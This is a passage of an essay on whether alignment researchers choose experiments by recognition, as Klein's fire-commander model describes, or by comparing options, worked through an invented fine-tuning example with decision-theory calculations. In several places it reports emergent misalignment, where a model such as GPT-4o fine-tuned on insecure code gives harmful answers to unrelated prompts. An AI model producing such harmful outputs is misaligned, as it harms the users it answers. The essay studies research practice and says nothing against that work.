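# Recognition-primed decision making as a model of how researchers choose their next experiment

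## The question and the two accounts of choice

Recognition-primed decision making (RPD) is a psychological model of how experienced people choose a course of action when time is short. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1985 to explain how fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire, could act without listing and analysing options. The most important claim, according to the *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* page on Klein's website, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. Later studies surveyed in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) found military officers and medical staff deciding in the same way.

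It is much less clear whether scientists pick their experiments like this or by comparing alternatives. The question matters in practice for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The field is young, and Neel Nanda (2025) says in *My research process* that nobody in his own branch, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), can just memorise a standard method and apply it. A great deal therefore depends on what individual researchers decide to try.

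### A result two days before a meeting

In an invented example, a researcher fine-tunes a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by continuing its training on a small, narrow dataset so that it gets better at one job. Before and after fine-tuning, she asks the model 200 questions unrelated to that job. The number of harmful answers rises from 4 (2%) to 22 (11%). Her research group meets in two days, and a training run takes a night, so she has time for two. What does she run next?

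The numbers are made up, but the phenomenon is real, and researchers call it emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming, even though fine-tuning on a narrow task ought to change little beyond how a model does that task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) starts from this finding.

She has several sensible options. She could repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed to see whether the 11% figure is stable. (Chance variation in the individual answers is unlikely to explain the gap between 4 and 22 out of 200, which is more than three and a half standard errors.) She could run a benign control by fine-tuning the same model on a harmless dataset of similar size and format. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched controls like this to isolate the effect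 of the harmful data. It also filters out answers that only carry over content from the training domain. She could do the same by reading all 22 answers herself.

Or she could leave training alone and sort her 200 questions by how close each is to the training data in the original model's internal representation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If her harmful answers come mostly from the closest questions, she has part of an explanation by lunchtime. The paper also found that the effect depends heavily on the format of the training data, so another candidate experiment is to reformat the dataset and train again.

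If she chooses by option comparison, she asks what each of these candidates would cost, whether it would finish before the meeting and how far the result could change her mind. Then she runs the one that comes out best. She may do this in a spreadsheet or in her head in half a minute. Either way, she considers at least two candidates together and judges them against each other.

Now suppose she chooses as Klein's commanders did. She has seen a number jump after fine-tuning perhaps a dozen times, and this looks to her like a jump nobody has controlled for. As she recognizes this, she thinks of the benign control. She imagines the overnight run and what she could tell the group given either result, sees no problem, and starts it. If she had seen a problem, she would have changed the plan or moved on to the next idea. Even if she went through three candidates this way, it would not be option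 comparison, because she would never weigh one against another.

Under either account, a researcher could end up running the same control. If a colleague asks her that day why she didn't try another seed, she will probably answer with a comparison (another seed would have been less informative), but she may have first made that comparison when asked. An observer who has only the experiment and her stated reason can't tell how she chose.

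### Three kinds of research decision

Choosing what to run before the meeting is a next-step decision, a choice of what to run or check next within a project. Researchers make many of these decisions, each within minutes or days. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the daily work of research as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions". Researchers also find out fairly soon whether a step was any good. Nanda estimates that feedback on designing an experiment or interpreting a plot takes minutes to days.

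Project choice is the choice of which problem to work on for weeks or months. In the invented case, it is whether to study emergent misalignment at all. Researchers usually have days or weeks to think, read, ask around and try something small. Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) describes a range from a long search across several areas to a mentor handing over a problem. Feedback is slow, and Nanda says it can take months or years to learn whether a problem was worth picking.

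Researchers also have to decide when to stop or change direction. If the benign control produces 11% harmful answers too, the narrow dataset is no longer the explanation, and she has to ask whether there is still a project. She has no outside deadline for this decision, so she can make it in a minute, put it off for a quarter, or never notice that stopping was possible. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (Price, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a biologist whose organisms kept crawling off the plate recalls, "I ended up just switching to a different strain". That doesn't sound like someone who drew up a list of options, though a single remembered sentence is weak evidence either way.

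Next-step decisions and project choices are worth separating because recognition depends on a stock of earlier cases, ideally ones whose outcome the person learned. A working researcher may make hundreds of next-step decisions in a year but only one or two project choices. Klein's model could therefore describe next-step decisions well and project choices badly, so evidence about one shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

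### Time pressure without an emergency

Klein based his model on emergencies. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) reports that the first fire chief he interviewed said, "I don't make decisions." The chief said he just followed protocol, then admitted that nobody had written it down. In Klein et al. (1993), *Decision Making in Action*, Klein presented the model as one of *rapid* decision making.

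Researchers also work under time pressure, though of a different sort. Nanda tells the people he supervises to start writing up a month before a conference deadline, so they have to divide that month between their last experiments and the first draft. Newcomers to alignment often enter through fellowships that last only a few months, and in that time they must find a question, answer it and have something to show.

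Experiments also need compute, or processor time, which groups book in advance or share. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reproduces this constraint on a small scale in a test of AI models and human experts. Each participant gets 40 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and 120 hours of elapsed time. Participants run one experiment at a time and must stop when either allowance runs out.

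Those budgets also show how little the researcher's situation resembles a fire commander's. The 40 hours count only while the chip is busy. Someone who used up both allowances would have had 80 hours, two thirds of the total, to write code, read and think while the chip was idle. A fire grows while the commander deliberates, but the researcher's 22 harmful answers won't change overnight. Her deadline limits how many runs she can finish, and choosing faster doesn't shorten a run. Five minutes spent comparing candidates before a ten-hour run adds less than 1% to the time. A poor choice wastes a night and some money, and she can usually ask a colleague first.

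Price and colleagues make the same distinction. Earlier interview research on experts dealt mostly with firefighters, power plant operators, military technicians and nurses, whose skills tend to be time-sensitive, while scientists and engineers solve problems that take much longer and are less time-critical. Research probably comes closest to a firefighter's time pressure when an expensive run is visibly going wrong. In *TasteVal*, participants can watch the measurements arrive and cancel at any moment, so each minute they hesitate over a failing run uses up budget.

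So time pressure alone is a weak reason to expect researchers to decide the way fire officers do. Two better reasons are that researchers make so many next-step decisions that comparing options carefully before each one would take up the day, and that experienced researchers may think of the right check whether or not they are in a hurry.

### Research taste, and what hangs on the answer

Researchers call whatever guides these choices "research taste", but they don't agree on what it covers. On the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish, the entry for *Research Taste* defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Two rules for good research taste*, describes it as reflexive scepticism or excitement about a new idea, strong enough in extreme cases to make his heart beat faster. Defining taste as a reflex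 partly assumes an answer to the question of how researchers choose.

Other definitions leave the mental process open. Jaffe and Sherburn mean the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, means the judgement of which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. Someone could exercise taste in either sense by explicit calculation, for example in a spreadsheet. Nanda includes both gut feeling and an explicit framework that a researcher reasons through and can use to overrule that feeling. Here, research taste means the judgement by which researchers pick problems and experiments, often before they can give reasons, and the dispute is over how often that happens.

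Two practical matters depend on the answer, and the first is how to train people. If good researchers mostly compare options, a supervisor can teach juniors to write down five candidate experiments, estimate what each would reveal, and check the estimates afterwards. If good researchers mostly recognise what to do, juniors will learn more from seeing many cases with quick, honest feedback. Nanda's advice is closer to the second approach. He likens taste to a poorly initialised neural network that needs plenty of data, and he suggests that juniors predict a mentor's answer before asking for it. However, one of his sample questions, "Should I run experiment A or B?", is a comparison. The two kinds of training may be compatible, but a three-month fellowship is too short for much of both.

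The other is what happens when AI systems start to make these choices. Anthropic reports that its models can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that the question for its staff is shifting to "Which of these experiments is worth running?" So far people still seem to make that choice. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment of AI agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found no evidence that any company relied on the agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

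A company that wants to delegate more of the choice of experiments to an AI system needs to know how experts make that choice. If they compare options, the company can ask the system for its candidate experiments and criteria and check each one. If they recognise what to do from experience, they may construct their written reasons afterwards, and a model trained on those reasons would then learn the explanations instead of how the experts chose.

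Current tests of AI taste are each built around one of the two accounts of choice. Kanke has each model propose five small experiments and rank them before any of them runs, which requires comparing options. In *TasteVal*, the participant describes an experiment, reads the report and then designs the next, without having to consider alternatives. If human experts rarely rank five candidates at once, Kanke's format measures a skill they may not be good at either.

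### The missing study

The direct way to find out would be to interview alignment researchers about each decision in real past projects, and code whether they thought of one option or several and, if several, whether they compared them. No published study seems to have done this, based on searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web.

Price and colleagues come closest. They interviewed 52 experienced scientists, engineers and doctors. In the 31 structured interviews, each person talked through a problem from their own work that they had eventually solved. Only one of those 31 people was a computer scientist. The interview borrowed from the critical decision method, widely used in Klein's field, which takes an expert back through one difficult incident, decision by decision. Coders then matched the transcripts to a list of decisions, eventually 29, such as which information to collect and whether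 the approach was working. On average, an interview contained 85% of the 29 decisions.

But the coders recorded only that a choice had happened, not how the person made it. Price and colleagues left out the "how" because people recall what they did far more reliably than why they did it, and because the "how" varied greatly between disciplines and individuals. The coders also counted an action as a decision whenever it implied that the expert had picked it over alternatives, so a researcher who never thought of an alternative would look the same in their tables as one who weighed six. *Making expert processes visible* (2022) gets a little nearer to the "how". It reports interviews with 11 theorists, coded for actions, the cues behind them and how the theorists made sense of what they saw, but its subject is their use of assumptions and analogies.

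The remaining evidence is indirect. Interviewers have used the critical decision method with firefighters, engineers and people who reverse-engineer software. Psychologists have tested how good a person's first option tends to be and when to trust it. Observers have watched scientists plan experiments, and alignment researchers have written at length about their own habits, though the usual doubts about self-report apply. Other studies have scored choices against their outcomes, for chemists picking reactions and AI models picking next steps. We can learn a good deal from these scores about who chose well, but very little about how they chose.

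## How the recognition-primed model works

An observer needs a more exact account of recognition than "it just came to her" to tell whether a researcher recognised her next experiment or picked it from a list. Klein gives one in his chapter of Klein et al., where he also describes the mental simulation that follows recognition.

The chapter's main example is a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke at the front, walks round the side and finds the laundry chute alight in the basement. He judges it to be a vertical shaft fire that has only just started. That judgment gives him a plausible goal, to put the fire out before it gets out of control. It also lets him identify the cue that matters now, which is how far up the shaft the fire has gone. He expects his crews to be able to get above it in time, and he knows the typical action is to send teams with hoses to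 the first and second floors.

Klein calls these goals, cues, expectancies and actions. The expectancies matter because they are the only part of the model that can show the commander he has misread the situation. If the crews get upstairs and the fire is already above them, he learns that the plan failed and that he misread the building.

A fire commander recognises a type of fire. Klein had expected commanders to recall particular past fires and copy what worked, but they could rarely name one, even when interviewers prompted them. He explains that long experience had merged the individual cases into a sense of what is typical. ShadowBox Training compares this to making toast, which people do without remembering a particular breakfast. This is a reason for caution in applying the model to a young field, where a researcher who has seen only a dozen odd results after fine-tuning may still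 be recalling individual cases.

### The three versions

In the simplest version of the model, the person recognises the situation and does the obvious thing. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, counts this as a decision because someone else, perhaps with less experience, could reasonably have done something different, even if the person never noticed a decision point. He suspects that this simplest version is the most common.

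In the second version, the person has a moment to imagine the action before taking it. During a forest fire, a command team planned to move its crews along a key road. A staff member pointed out that a slight change in the wind could bring the fire across it. The others agreed, closed the road and switched to a less convenient one. They rejected the first road because the risk was unacceptable, and took the next without comparing the two.

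Often the flaw is repairable, and then the person changes the plan and imagines it again. Klein thinks this gives simulation an edge over comparison: someone who picks the best of five options ends up with one of those five as it stood, whereas someone who plays an option through may improve it. (Nothing stops a person from comparing five options and then repairing the winner, so the advantage belongs to simulation, and comparison doesn't rule it out.)

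The third version begins when the situation is unfamiliar or something unexpected happens. In the apartment building, the crews reported that the fire had passed the second floor. The commander went back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the hall. All four products of recognition changed together. His goal became search and rescue, the front stairway became the important cue, he now feared that the fire would spread faster than people could get out, and his action was to stop fighting the fire and call a second alarm. He made this change without weighing firefighting against rescue. Everyone got out, though the building was lost.

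When a situation is unclear, people build a story that would account for the evidence. If there are two candidate stories, they may build both and judge which is more plausible. So the model allows people to compare explanations, but not actions. This matters a good deal for research, where people choose experiments largely to distinguish between explanations.

Story-building can also go badly wrong. The 1993 chapter describes an Israeli general who had to decide whether an off-course aircraft was a threat. He was prepared to believe it was a lost commercial flight until it seemed about to land and then fled west. He tried and failed to imagine an honest pilot doing that, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and should be forced down. It was a lost Libyan airliner, and more than a hundred people died. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy.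 That seems generous, because the general could rule out only the innocent explanations he thought of. A researcher trying to explain a strange result has the same limitation.

### Simon's stopping rule and de Groot's chess players

Klein took his stopping rule from Herbert Simon, who used the word satisficing for accepting the first option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), which applies Klein's model to programmers checking one another's code, describes the rule in the same way. How well the rule works depends on the order in which options come to mind. Looking further wastes time if the first option is usually close to the best, but if the order is poor, the person stops early on a mediocre option and never finds out that there was a better one. Klein's case therefore rests largely on the claim that experience brings a good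 option to mind first.

The simulation half of the model resembles how chess players think. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, asked players to think aloud over a position and noticed that they kept returning to the same move, following it a little further or against a different reply each time. He called this progressive deepening. Klein's commanders also follow one line in depth. But de Groot's players usually considered more than one first move, going back and forth between them, so their thinking falls somewhere between the commanders' approach and a side-by-side comparison of options.

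### The invented case, three ways

In the simple version of recognition-primed decision making, the researcher whose fine-tuned model went from 4 harmful answers in 200 to 22 recognizes a familiar situation, a jump that nobody has controlled for. Her goal is to say at the meeting whether the narrow dataset is to blame. The relevant cue is the missing comparison run, and the other plots can wait. She expects that harmless training data would leave the rate near 2%. Her action is to run the benign control, which she starts before lunch.

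In the second version, she first imagines presenting the result. The harmless dataset on her disk is ordinary prose, while her narrow dataset uses a single question-and-answer template. She imagines that the control comes out at 2%, somebody asks whether the template caused the jump, and she has no answer. So she rewrites the harmless data into the same template, imagines the meeting again and starts the run. If the rewriting would have taken a week, she would have dropped the control and moved on to the next idea that came to mind.

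In the third version she opens the 22 answers to find an example for her slides. She expects bad advice, but 14 of them are chunks of training text pasted under questions about cooking and travel, and the automatic scorer had marked them as harmful. She had seen the situation as an uncontrolled jump, and now sees it as a leak of training material plus 8 answers that may be something else. The difference between 8 out of 200 and 4 out of 200 is only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Her goal is now to find out whether there is any effect left. The typical action is to fix the scorer and ask both models the questions several more times, which requires no training run.

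She never compared two experiments. But in the second version, she saw that the control would run well and still leave the question open, a problem a commander doesn't have.

### An experiment has to teach something

A fire commander simulates an action to check whether it will work, and the more confidently he can picture the fire going out, the better the plan. Part of this applies unchanged to research. A researcher can imagine the data loading, the job fitting on the chip and the run finishing by morning, and she wants to be sure of all of it. But if she can predict the result with the same confidence, she has little reason to run the experiment.

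Information theory puts a number on this. For a yes/no result where "yes" has probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test with two equally likely outcomes gives 1 bit of information. If the researcher is 95% sure of the outcome, the test gives about 0.29 bits on average, and at 99% about 0.08. At 95%, the expected result gives 0.07 bits and the surprising one gives 4.3. So a check she is 95% sure about may still be worth running if it takes little effort and a surprise would ruin the project, which is why researchers run sanity checks.

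Those bits are also only an upper limit on what she can learn about her model, since a coin flip yields a full bit and teaches her nothing about it. Suppose she is 80% sure that the narrow data is responsible, and that the control would point to the right answer nine times in ten whether or not she is right. It would then come out high with probability 0.26 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so the result carries 0.83 bits. Of these, 0.47 are noise, the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if she knew the truth. Only about 0.36 bits bear on her question. Expected-value rules address how many nights and how much money those bits are worth.

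I think Klein's model can survive this with one more step. The researcher still thinks of an experiment and imagines carrying it out, but then she imagines each result that has a real chance of occurring and asks what she would do next. If she would do the same thing whatever happened, she changes the experiment or drops it. If different results would lead her to do different things, she runs it. A control at 2% would let her investigate what in the narrow data does the damage, and a control at 11% would rule out her explanation. If she ran another seed instead, a result of 10% or 12% would leave her still needing the control, and only a collapse to 3% would change her plans.

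In the amended model, the researcher still evaluates experiments serially. Each branch is a possible result of the one experiment she is considering, and she chooses the first experiment that would teach her enough. She has to imagine more than in the original model, and she can only branch on results she thinks of. No one would have thought of the pasted training text as a possible result.

In Klein's diagram, people look for more information when they don't recognise the situation and act once they do. For researchers, these are no longer separate steps, because running an experiment is a way of looking for information.

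Klein's account gives mixed evidence on whether the model fits researchers. He reports that people are more likely to use recognition when they are experienced, pressed for time and working in unstable conditions. They tend to use analysis when the data are abstract and alphanumeric, when the problem involves many combinations, when groups disagree, or when they must justify their choice. A researcher with a table of scores and a sceptical audience meets at least two of the conditions for analysis. However, the design engineers Klein studied had ample time and still mostly used recognition on difficult cases. He also warns that recognition can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception when the task is to work out the worst thing an enemy could do. Alignment researchers who look for the worst thing a model could do have a similar task.

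### Checking the first idea

Klein's model explains little about how people criticise their own reading of a situation before events prove it wrong. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, propose the Recognition/Metacognition model to fill this gap. They interviewed naval officers about real incidents and analysed nine in which an officer had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. The officers recognised patterns, as Klein would expect, but then tested what they had recognised.

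Officers use the test to look for three kinds of problem. The argument may be incomplete, as when an aircraft's movements show that it is military but not whether it is hostile. It may contain a conflict, as when the plane heads for the ship, which suggests it is hostile, but flies slowly, which suggests a routine patrol. Or it may be unreliable because it depends on an unexamined assumption. For example, a turn towards the ship looks threatening until someone realises that the plane is too far away to have seen it. Officers tend to check for these problems in that order, and they respond by collecting more data, searching their memory in a different way, or dropping an assumption to see what follows. Filling a gap in the argument may produce a conflict, which may expose a bad assumption.

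A control that Cohen and colleagues call the quick test determines whether any of this happens. People stop to think only when they have time, the situation is uncertain or new, and a mistake would have serious consequences. The invented researcher meets all three conditions because she can spare a few minutes, the result is odd, and a bad choice would waste one of her two nights. If the run took five minutes instead of a night, the third condition would fail and she might as well start it. The model therefore predicts that researchers will second-guess their first idea more than officers do, and more before long runs than short ones. Someone could check that prediction against a research group's logs.

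Her first explanation is that the narrow data caused the rise in harmful answers, because the rise followed training on that data. This kind of scrutiny would soon expose two faults in it. It is incomplete because she doesn't know what harmless data would do, so she needs the benign control. It is also unreliable because it relies on the scorer, so she needs to read the answers. She has found two good experiments by criticising one explanation, without drawing up a list.

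Cohen and colleagues strongly criticise decision theory, the formal method of assigning probabilities and values to possible outcomes. They object that it averages conflicting evidence, whereas an expert would take the conflict as a hint that some assumption is false, and experimenters would agree with them. They also object that an output such as "70% hostile" is no use in naval defence, since nobody can plan for an average. A researcher can use such a figure, though, because being 70% sure of an explanation shows roughly how much there is left to learn by testing it.

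*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, found that training officers in self-criticism did not lower their confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to information. This is some evidence against the worry that practising self-criticism makes people indecisive.

### The model as a calculation

Klein drew his model as a flow chart and didn't specify how a situation "matches", so people who program it have to decide. Canellas (2016), in *Judgment and Decision Making in Military Contexts*, points out that simulating this kind of decision has often taken complex computation, and lists a 2009 model by the psychologist Shane Mueller that draws on theories of recognition memory. Mueller's model is Bayesian and combines the evidence about the current situation with how common each kind of situation is and how reliable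 the source is.

Its core is Bayes' rule. The program stores a set of known situations S₁, S₂ and so on. Given some cues c, it works out for each one

P(Sᵢ | c) = P(c | Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ P(c | Sⱼ) P(Sⱼ)

and recognises the most probable. The action stored with that situation is the first option.

Suppose the researcher has seen a dozen earlier jumps in score. The content of the data caused six, any fine-tuning would have produced another three, and a faulty scorer caused the last three. Before looking further at a new jump, she would give these explanations probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Then she sees training text pasted into the answers. If this happens in 10% of cases of each of the first two kinds and in 70% of scoring faults, the probabilities become 20%, 10% and 70%, and "fix the scorer" becomes the leading option.

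A simple change lets the program account for how reliable a cue is. Suppose the researcher hasn't read the answers herself and is relying on a colleague who glanced at them. Half the time, his report is no better than a guess that would mention pasted text 30% of the time regardless of what the answers contained. The scoring fault then has a probability of only 45%, against 36% for the content of the data. These are too close to act on, so a well-designed program would collect more cues, which would implement the third version of Klein's model.

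The denominator of the formula is the total probability of the cues across all the stored situations, 0.25 in the first calculation. If it is tiny, no stored situation makes what she is seeing likely, and the program should treat that as a violated expectancy. Without this check, the program will always recognise something, because the probabilities over the known situations have to add up to 100%. The first people to see emergent misalignment had no stored situation for it, and a program without the check would have classified it with great confidence as a scoring fault or an ordinary side effect of training.

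The calculation covers only recognition, so a program would need a separate part to simulate the action. The calculation compares all the situations at once, which fits Klein's view that people may consider rival explanations of what is happening, but it never compares actions.

### What an observer could look for

| What to look at | Recognition-primed | Option comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Options before acting | One, or a second only after the first has failed | Two or more in play together |
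| How the person judges them | Each against the situation: would it run, would it teach enough? | Against each other, on cost, time or information |
| Signs of simulation | A step-by-step story, with repairs to the plan on the way | Scores, rankings, lists of pros and cons |
| What triggers a rethink | A broken expectation, or a flaw found while imagining | A new option, or a changed estimate |

Klein's coders classified a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly. This rule biases the count against his model, which makes a high count of recognition more impressive. But the count is also biased in the model's favour, because a commander who compared two options and forgot about it, or did so without being aware of it, is counted as having recognised what to do. Klein concedes that he cannot rule this out, but argues that the burden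 of proof lies with those who claim a hidden comparison, partly because people are unlikely to manage an analysis in under a minute. That is a good reason on a fireground, but it doesn't apply to a choice that a researcher had all afternoon to make.

The other difficulty is distinguishing comparisons of explanations from comparisons of actions. "It's either the scorer or the data" compares two explanations, which Klein's model permits. "I'd rather read the answers than train another seed, because it's quicker" compares two actions, which is option comparison. Researchers often do both in one statement, as in "The control will separate those explanations better than a seed would," so a coder needs a rule for such statements before starting.

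It also matters when a researcher lists her options. A proposal template may require three alternatives, and a researcher who has already chosen her experiment will invent the other two. The list can be evidence that she compared options only if she made it before choosing. Recordings of her thinking aloud, or timestamped notes, would show which option came first and whether the others came before or after she started setting up the run.

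## What comparing options would gain

Comparing experiments takes time, so it is worthwhile only when the improvement over the researcher's first idea outweighs that time. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, argues that the usual habits leave a lot of room for improvement. He used to do the parts of a project from easiest to hardest, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. Now he starts with the part from which he will learn most per hour about whether the project can work. He says he went from more than a year of little progress to about one finished project every four months. He also credits other changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ordering.

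### Which check to run first

Steinhardt's idea has an exact version for a project that must pass several independent checks. The researcher divides the cost of each check by the chance that it ends the project, and starts with the check that has the lowest result. Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane independently found this rule in the 1960s, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021). *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, also covers projects that need only one success, where the researcher divides by the chance of success instead.

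Suppose the invented researcher has moved to a smaller model that trains in four hours. She wants to know whether the jump in harmful answers deserves a project. She could read the transcripts (the model's full answers), train with new seeds, or run the benign control, and any of these could show that it doesn't. The control takes 20 hours because she first has to write a harmless dataset in the same template as the narrow one.

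| Check | Hours | Chance it ends the project | Hours divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the transcripts | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Train with new seeds | 4 | 30% | 13.3 |
| Fine-tune a benign control | 20 | 40% | 50 |

By the rule, she reads first, then trains the seeds, then runs the control. She always spends the half hour on reading. She reaches the seeds 80% of the time and the control 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), so on average she spends

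0.5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.56 × 20 = 14.9 hours

If she starts with the seeds and reads second, she takes 15.6 hours on average, compared with 22.6 if she does everything in reverse and about 18.7 if she picks an order at random.

Comparing two neighbouring checks shows why the rule works. If she reads before training the seeds, she has a 20% chance of saving 4 hours, which saves 48 minutes on average. If she trains the seeds first, she has a 30% chance of saving half an hour, which saves 9 minutes on average. Reading first therefore saves 39 more minutes on average, whatever she does afterwards. Any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair like this, and she can improve the order by swapping them.

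The control is the check most likely to end the project, and it was the first experiment the researcher thought of in the earlier versions of this example. Here it would be the worst place to start. Even if she then ran the other two checks in the best order, she would lose 7.3 hours on average, about a working day. Serial evaluation wouldn't prevent this, because it never prompts her to ask whether a quicker check could end the project sooner.

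An experienced researcher may think of reading the transcripts first because odd scores have fooled her before. She loses nothing by acting on her first idea. A colleague who thinks of the seeds first loses 39 minutes, but spending an hour comparing options to avoid that mistake would take him longer than the mistake itself.

A quick comparison, such as five minutes with a table like the one above, saves time on average if there is more than about a 1% chance that her first idea would have been the control. The gain is smaller when experiments are shorter. If each check took a sixtieth of the time, starting with the control would lose her about seven minutes, and five minutes of comparison would hardly be worth it. So the case for comparing is strong before an overnight run and weak for the small checks that fill most of a working day.

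### How good the estimates have to be

She doesn't need accurate numbers to rank the options. Reading would still rank above the seeds unless its chance of ending the project fell below 4%, and the seeds above the control unless their chance fell below 8%. Steinhardt sorts his tasks into rough bands of success probability because he doesn't trust himself to estimate more precisely. He is better at predicting how long a task will take, with an average error of about 30% when he is in practice.

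It matters more when a failure shows itself. Steinhardt gives the example of an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of failing, and a hard one that takes four hours and has a 60% chance. If people only learn of a failure at the end of a task, starting with the easy one saves 24 minutes on average, against 18 for the hard one. But if a failure can show up at any moment, the better measure is the failure rate

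λ = ln(1/s) / t

where s is the chance of success and t the time the task takes. The easy task then has a rate of 0.0035 per minute and the hard one 0.0038, so the hard task narrowly goes first. A training run that is going wrong often shows it early, and that is a reason to start risky runs sooner than the simple rule suggests.

Steinhardt also looks for a quicker version of each task that would expose the same failure. He calls this de-risking. Before building a large dataset, for example, he would download a few thousand examples and read some of them. The invented researcher could de-risk her control by writing a tenth of the harmless dataset and training on that. No jump would be weak evidence, but a large jump would already cast doubt on her explanation.

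Her checks also aren't independent. A scorer that mistakes pasted training text for harm would probably make the same mistake on the control, so part of the control's 40% chance of ending the project comes from a fault she would find by reading the transcripts. If every scoring fault also spoiled the control, clean transcripts would lower that chance to 25%. The order of the checks stays the same here, but it could change in other cases, so she should revise her estimates after each result instead of fixing the order in advance.

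Steinhardt also warns that a failed experiment usually rules out only one way of carrying out an idea, not the idea itself. He once spent months trying different approaches before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have seen from the data he had within a couple of weeks. The averages above leave out this drawback of judging options one at a time. Someone who drops each approach as it fails may never compare the failures.

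### When the long shot goes first

The ordering rule suits checks, where one failure ends the work. A researcher choosing between projects is looking for a success, and some successes are worth much more than others. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a simple version of this problem. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each one and the odds of the prizes inside. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, then keeps only the best prize.

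Weitzman gives every box an index, z, which he calls its reservation price. It is the size of the guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping that prize and paying to open the box. If opening a box takes no time, z solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box and X is the unknown prize. In words, the cost equals the average amount by which the box would beat z. Pandora opens the box with the highest index first, and stops as soon as she holds a prize larger than the index of every box still closed.

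Many projects either work or don't. If a project pays v with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes c = p(v − z), which gives

z = v − c/p

Suppose project A costs 2 and has a 50% chance of paying 10, while project B costs 3 and has a 10% chance of paying 60. Taken alone, each is worth 3 on average (5 − 2 for A, 6 − 3 for B), and A is five times as likely to work. Under Weitzman's rule, the researcher still starts with B, because its index is 60 − 3/0.1 = 30 and A's is 10 − 2/0.5 = 6.

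Starting with B is worth −3 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, because she can still try A if B fails. Starting with A is worth 5.5, provided that she goes on to try B even if A works. The difference of 0.2 comes from the 10% of cases in which B works and she doesn't have to spend 2 on A. She saves nothing when A works first, because B is still worth trying.

A gain of 0.2 is small, and the relative gain is no bigger in Weitzman's own example. A company can develop a safe technology, which saves it 100 or 55 with equal probability, or a risky one, which saves it 240 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing. The safe technology is cheaper and quicker to develop, and on its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for the risky one. The company should still develop the risky one first, but the gain is less than 1%. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one.

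Stopping too early loses much more. If the researcher starts with A and stops when it works, her plan is worth only 4.5. That is 1.2 less than the best plan, and 1.0 of the loss comes from stopping after A succeeds. The serious objection to satisficing over projects is that a person who takes the first workable project and is content when it works will rarely get to the long shots.

A satisficer could avoid the loss by having a higher standard. If the researcher counted nothing below 30 as good enough, she would carry on after A succeeded. She can work out each project's index separately, since it depends only on that project. But to know that 30 is the right standard, she has to know that something like B exists, so she must have looked at more than one project before settling.

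Weitzman acknowledges that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. It no longer holds if the searcher can open only some of the boxes. In his example, a company that could develop only one technology should choose the safe one, and someone on a three-month fellowship is in a similar position. The rule can also fail if the prizes are related, or if people can abandon a project halfway. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) lets the searcher take a box without opening it, as a researcher might commit to a project without a pilot study, and finds that both the search order and the stopping rule may change.

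The assumption that only the best prize counts is probably the one that fits research worst. A researcher keeps the credit for every paper. If she could keep the payoffs of both A and B, she would do both projects, expect a total of 6, and have no reason to prefer either order. Weitzman notes that when some rewards arrive during the search, it may be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that brings a modest reward.

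*Exploit or Explore?*, an analysis of how structural biology labs divided their resources among projects, gives some evidence that labs take account of what they could learn by exploring. In simulations where the labs did not explore, their output and citations fell substantially. The analysis leaves open whether anyone in the labs compared projects explicitly or simply had a good feel for which ones deserved a try.

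### What a single experiment is worth

Most next-step decisions fall between killing a project and choosing a new one. The researcher wants to learn something that will help her choose well later. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) is a tutorial on this problem for laboratory scientists. In one of its cases, a team could make perhaps 100,000 versions of a cancer drug but had the budget to test only 40 or 50. Experience could suggest where to start, but nobody could recognise the best molecule on sight.

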